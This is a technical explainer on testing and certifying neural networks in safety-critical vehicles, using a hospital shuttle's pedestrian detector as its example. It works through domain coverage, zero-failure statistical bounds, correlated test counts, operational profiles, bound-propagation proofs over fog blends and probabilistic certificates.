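In its experiments, TestifAI trains a statistical model on results from one and two perturbations, then uses it to estimate results for three and four without testing every combination. On five classification tasks, these estimates had an aggregate error below 7%, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. The aggregate error can be low even when the error on one combination is large, so the estimates are better for choosing what to test next than for deciding to skip a dangerous combination.

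### A checklist for the whole domain

To cover the whole domain, as EASA asks for test data and stability checks, an applicant has to turn it into a finite list. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method for this, published in April. It has five steps:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
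2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, either through physical laws or statistically.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into ranges, called bins, with finer bins where the parameter matters more.
5. Compare the tests with the list of bin combinations, and add tests until none is empty.

The measure of completeness is

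coverage = combinations with at least one test / all combinations that remain after step 3

and the domain counts as covered only when this equals 1.

Stefani and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs have 55,296,000 possible combinations, based on 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until the two aircraft are closest, and nine possible previous advisories. They reduced this to 192,000 by using one bin each for the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed.

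Physics removed more. A conflict requires the aircraft to come within 100 ft vertically, and the system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft per minute. If the other aircraft flies level, the largest relevant difference in altitude with τ seconds left is

100 ft + (3,200 / 60) × τ

With 10 seconds left, aircraft more than 633 ft apart can't come into conflict in time, so the method removed those encounters. It also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

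An existing collection of 1.97 million data points covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The collection was not designed for coverage, but the low figure is a reason not to judge a test set by its size. The method also lists the combinations that have no data, so engineers know which scenarios to add.

The reductions deserve more scrutiny than the final percentage. Stefani and colleagues write that their method preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but reducing two inputs to a single bin each removed 99.7% of the original combinations. If the system gives bad advice only after one particular previous advisory, a bin can count as covered even though no test includes that case. Full coverage would also apply only to encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only while they keep doing so, and a wrong advisory could change that.

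Coverage shows which regions have been tested but, as Stefani and colleagues stress, does not show that the system behaved correctly there. A single test is enough to cover a bin. For the shuttle, an image at 248 m visibility would cover a bin from 200 to 250 m, although the detector's recall falls from 0.85 at 240 m to 0.40 at 200 m.

Images add a further difficulty because a list of parameters captures little of what they show. For example, two photographs can match on all ten parameters even though only one has a striped fence behind the pedestrian. EASA's Concept Paper acknowledges that nobody can codify all possible backgrounds.

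### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shuttle passes *n* tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set the chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

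p ≈ 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, engineers who see no failures in 300 tests can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. One failure in the 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

By the rule of three, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a very large number of error-free tests. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares image classifiers with the failure rates in safety standards. The lowest aviation level in that comparison allows about one failure in 1,000 hours, and the lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter. To meet the aviation level, a classifier that processes ten images per second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. Demonstrating this would take 3,000 hours without an error, or 108 million images.

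Lohn's calculation treats every wrong image as a failure, though Lohn notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts. Testing the whole vehicle would still take a great deal of driving. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, cite an estimate that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate an improvement on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. The rule of three gives about 2 billion km if no fatal accident happens during testing, and the larger figure presumably allows for a few.

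### Fifty thousand tests that are worth 1,100

Perturbing existing scenes seems to be an easy way to get many tests. The engineers could perturb each of 1,000 scenes in 50 ways and run 50,000 tests. If the detector passed them all, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.006%.

But the 50 versions of a scene show the same person in the same coat in front of the same wall, so their results tend to agree. Suppose each result has variance *v* and any two results from the same scene have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *m* results then consists of *m* terms of size *v* and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of size ρ*v*. Dividing by *m*² gives

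variance of the average = (v / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For independent results it would be *v* / *m*. The last factor therefore shows by how much the dependence shrinks the value of the data:

equivalent independent tests = total tests / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 versions and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.9 = 45.1, so the 50,000 tests give about as much information as 1,100 independent tests.

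| Correlation within a scene | Equivalent independent tests | Bound on the failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 8,475 | 0.035% |
| 0.5 | 1,961 | 0.15% |
| 0.9 | 1,109 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

The bounds in the last column are approximate because the formula strictly applies only to averages. Adding perturbations of the same scenes barely helps when the correlation is high. Testing every scene in 500 ways would raise the equivalent number from 1,109 to 1,111, and adding two new scenes would have the same effect.

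If the tests produce no failures, the engineers can't calculate the correlation, because all the results are identical. The cautious choice is to count scenes and claim a bound of 0.30%, but even that assumes the scenes are independent. If all 1,000 come from ten mornings, they aren't independent, because each morning's sun, puddles and parked vans appear in about a hundred scenes.

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the population the tests came from. If the engineers picked the 50 perturbations from a software library, the 0.30% bound applies to scenes under that library's perturbations, in equal proportions, and not to the hospital grounds.

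### From a stress test to a failure rate in service

As with the weighted average for performance, engineers can use a failure rate under stress to estimate the failure rate in service only if they know how often the stress condition occurs. The detector's 60% miss rate in fog adds 1.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate if 2% of pedestrians appear in fog, but only 0.06 points if 0.1% do.

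The list of conditions with their frequencies is the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine it with robustness tests. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the failure rate in each cell by testing random inputs from it, and add up:

failure rate = Σ (share of operation in the cell × failure rate in the cell)

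Both factors are estimates, so the result needs a margin. For one cell, the variance of the product is

F²·var(S) + S²·var(F) + var(S)·var(F)

where *S* is the estimated share, *F* the estimated failure rate and var the variance of each estimate. They add the variances of all cells and set the upper bound, for 95% confidence, at the estimated total plus 1.645 standard deviations.

Suppose fog's share for the shuttle is 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the failure rate in fog is 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For fog alone, the formula gives an estimated contribution of 1.2%, with an upper bound of 1.72%. If the engineers tested in fog until they knew the failure rate exactly, the bound would fall only to 1.69%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the weather records, so the money is better spent on a visibility gauge.

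The method of Zhao and colleagues depends on five assumptions:

- The estimates for shares and failure rates are independent of each other.
- Inputs with different right answers are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal this distance.
- The data are a random sample from operation.
- A cell smaller than the minimum distance has only one right answer.
- In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.

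The third assumption is often false, as they acknowledge, because developers usually collect roughly equal numbers of examples per class. The fifth is harder to accept. Many cells contain no labelled data, and in those cells the method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. If the model always gives the same wrong answer in such a cell, its estimated failure rate there is zero. The assumption rules this case out, but the assessment is supposed to find out whether the model performs well in regions without data.

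The number of cells is a practical obstacle. In their main illustration, Zhao and colleagues divide a square of inputs into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. A third dimension would raise this to 15.6 million, and a camera image has hundreds of thousands of dimensions. They list scalability and the lack of labelled data as open difficulties. The shuttle's engineers could instead use a few dozen weather conditions as cells, but the failure rate would then vary within each cell.

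A profile also affects which failures are worth looking for. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that searches for damaging inputs can waste effort on inputs that hardly ever occur. Stefani and colleagues take the opposite approach and require a test in every bin, however rare. The profile is the better guide for estimating the failure rate. But a failure in a rare condition can still kill somebody, and a hospital shuttle may meet its rarest conditions on the day of a major accident.

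### Proving a property for every input in a set

Formal verification computes limits that the output can't exceed for any input in a mathematically defined set, so it doesn't rely on sampling. For neural networks, the usual technique is bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer.

Take a tiny network whose input *x* is the strength of a disturbance, from 0 to 1, and whose output is a steering error:

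output = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.5)

Tests at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 both give an error of 0, but the largest error, 0.5, occurs halfway between them. Bound propagation can't miss this error because it bounds the output over the whole interval. The first term and the amount subtracted from it both lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 1.

This bound is correct but loose, because it doesn't account for both terms depending on the same *x*. Cutting the range into pieces tightens it. With two pieces, the bounds are −0.5 and 1, and with four they are −0.25 and 0.75. If the largest safe error is 0.8, four pieces are enough to prove that the network is safe but one piece isn't, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the network is unsafe.

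Most proofs of this kind cover a small region around one image, in which every pixel may change independently by a small amount. Enlarging the region to include fog doesn't work, because it then also includes images that no detector can pass. In fog at the shuttle's limit, the dark coat 50 m away brightens from 0.10 to 0.54, so the region has to allow changes of 0.44 per pixel. It then also contains an image in which the coat has brightened to 0.35 and the pale wall behind it has darkened from 0.60 to 0.35, making the pedestrian invisible.

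### Every strength of fog between two images

Ghalan and colleagues found a way to include large changes. They trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car in CARLA. On each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road, one network learned from clear images only and another from images in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. At many points along the road, they captured a clear image and one from exactly the same position in a bad condition. They then defined every blend of the two:

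image(s) = clear + s × (bad − clear), with s from 0 to 1

Fog can change every pixel greatly, but the set of foggy images has only one unknown, the fog's strength *s*. For each position, the researchers divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces and used CROWN, an established form of bound propagation, to calculate an upper limit on how far the steering could deviate from its value on the clear image. They then averaged these deviations along the road. A network was certified if the average stayed within a tolerance for every possible choice of strengths, including a different strength at each position.

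The tolerance comes from the room in the lane. A 2.164 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane can move 0.668 m to either side. If a steering error Δ (in radians) lasts for *T* seconds, a car with speed *v* and distance *L* between its axles moves sideways by

offset = v² T² Δ / (2L)

At 8.94 m/s (20 mph), with *L* = 3.005 m and *T* = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 m margin. Ghalan and colleagues chose this *T* to fit the highway drives and kept it for the arterial road.

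One calculation for the arterial road covers 133 positions and takes a few minutes. Testing every combination of only ten strengths at each position would require 10¹³³ drives.

They also drove each network for three laps in each condition. Leaving out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition, there were 12 cases. On the highway, proof and driving agreed in all six. On the arterial road they agreed in four, and in the other two the car stayed in its lane but the network got no certificate. These are the four most informative cases on the arterial road, with the average deviation as a multiple of the tolerance:

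| Training and condition | Laps | Deviation at full strength | Worst deviation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog | Left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01, at strength 0.41 |
| Clear only, low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87, at strength 0.60 |
| All conditions, fog | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.18, with varying strength |
| All conditions, night | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.21, with varying strength |

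In the first two rows, the deviation is largest at an intermediate strength, as in the tiny network above. Both would have passed if the deviation had been calculated only at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure occurred between the test cases.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The car left its lane at full strength (1), where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance, so an excess at strength 0.41 can't explain the failure. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths. More likely, the average misses some failures. The positions are about 1.6 seconds apart, so an error that lasts 1.85 seconds affects only one or two of the 133. An error of ten times the tolerance at two positions adds only 0.15 times the tolerance to the average, and errors to the left and right cancel out. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using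 the worst single position instead, but this rejected networks that drove well.

The certificate also does not account for how well the network steers in clear weather. On the arterial road, the network trained on all conditions strayed up to 0.40 m from the centre in clear weather, using 59% of the available room. It received a certificate for low sun, where it strayed 0.67 m and used all of the available room.

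The last two rows are real counterexamples only if the fog or darkness can change completely about every 14 m. Still, the refusal in fog may have been sensible. When the team trained 16 more networks for the arterial road in the same way, none passed a stricter driving test, and every one that reached the fog laps failed there.

What the calculation proves, then, is a limit on the average change in steering, for all blends of pairs of images from fixed positions. It doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. The step from one to the other relies on several assumptions:

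- The car drives at a constant 20 mph, and the 1.85 seconds fitted on one road apply to another.
- The simulator's images resemble real ones.
- Only one bad condition occurs at a time. The set has no rain, because the simulator's rain changes randomly from frame to frame.
- A blend of two images looks like a weaker form of the condition.

The last assumption is only roughly true for fog. By the fog equation, an equal blend of a clear image and one with 200 m visibility gives a person 10 m away the contrast they would have in fog with 420 m visibility. The equivalent visibility is 520 m for a person at 50 m and 700 m for a person at 100 m, so the blend doesn't match any uniform fog. Ghalan and colleagues tried the fog equation itself, but the networks reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog, although the images looked similar.

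The networks are also small, with about 5,000 to 102,000 neurons, and they output a single steering value. A pedestrian detector is usually much larger and returns a list of boxes, which makes it harder to define a deviation and to compute a tight bound.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Where a proof is out of reach, a probabilistic certificate may be possible. The bound that EASA asks for under LM-04, on the gap between the errors in development and in service, has this form:

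P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the chance of drawing a data set for which the gap is 5 percentage points or more is at most 1%.

One classical bound, which EASA quotes, depends on the number of training images *n* and on a measure of the model's complexity, *d*:

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

If *d* and *n* are both a million, the bound is 0.83, which is useless. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 3.5 billion images. A separate test set avoids the complexity term. For *n* independent test images, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

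gap < √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 2,000 images and δ = 0.05, the gap is below 2.7 percentage points.

Another kind of certificate concerns a single image. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p* under the noise, no change smaller than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

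can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate is probabilistic because *p* comes from a finite number of noisy copies.

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. This is the total distance over all pixel values, and a 224 × 224 image in three colours has 150,528 of them. If they all change equally, each can change by at most 0.0015, less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels, while fog causes changes hundreds of times larger.

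### Conditions that nobody modelled

All of these guarantees depend on describing the domain with the right parameters. If steam from the hospital laundry is left out, a covering array has no column for it. An operational profile gives it a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimated failure rate even if the detector misses everybody in the steam. The rule of three covers steam only if the tests came from a population that includes it. A proof about blends of clear and foggy images doesn't apply to a white plume with sharp edges, and EASA's bound holds only if the inputs in operation have the same distribution as the data.

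Performance doesn't necessarily collapse at the edge of the modelled set. Lohn found that the accuracy of some models fell only gradually as images became less like the training data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how accurate a model would be in steam.

The engineers can put a number on how often such conditions occur. Let *b* be a bound on the failure rate under modelled conditions and *u* the share of operation that the model leaves out. Even if the shuttle always fails there, the total can't exceed

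b + u

People could estimate *u* by reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen moments of operation. If every one fits the model, *u* is below 0.3%, again by the rule of three. If *b* is also at 0.3%, the total is below 0.6% with 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

This is far from the rates in safety standards, and it requires a reviewer to notice what is unusual. A reviewer can easily spot a plume of steam, but may see nothing unusual in a reflection on a wet road and label the moment "light rain, good visibility".
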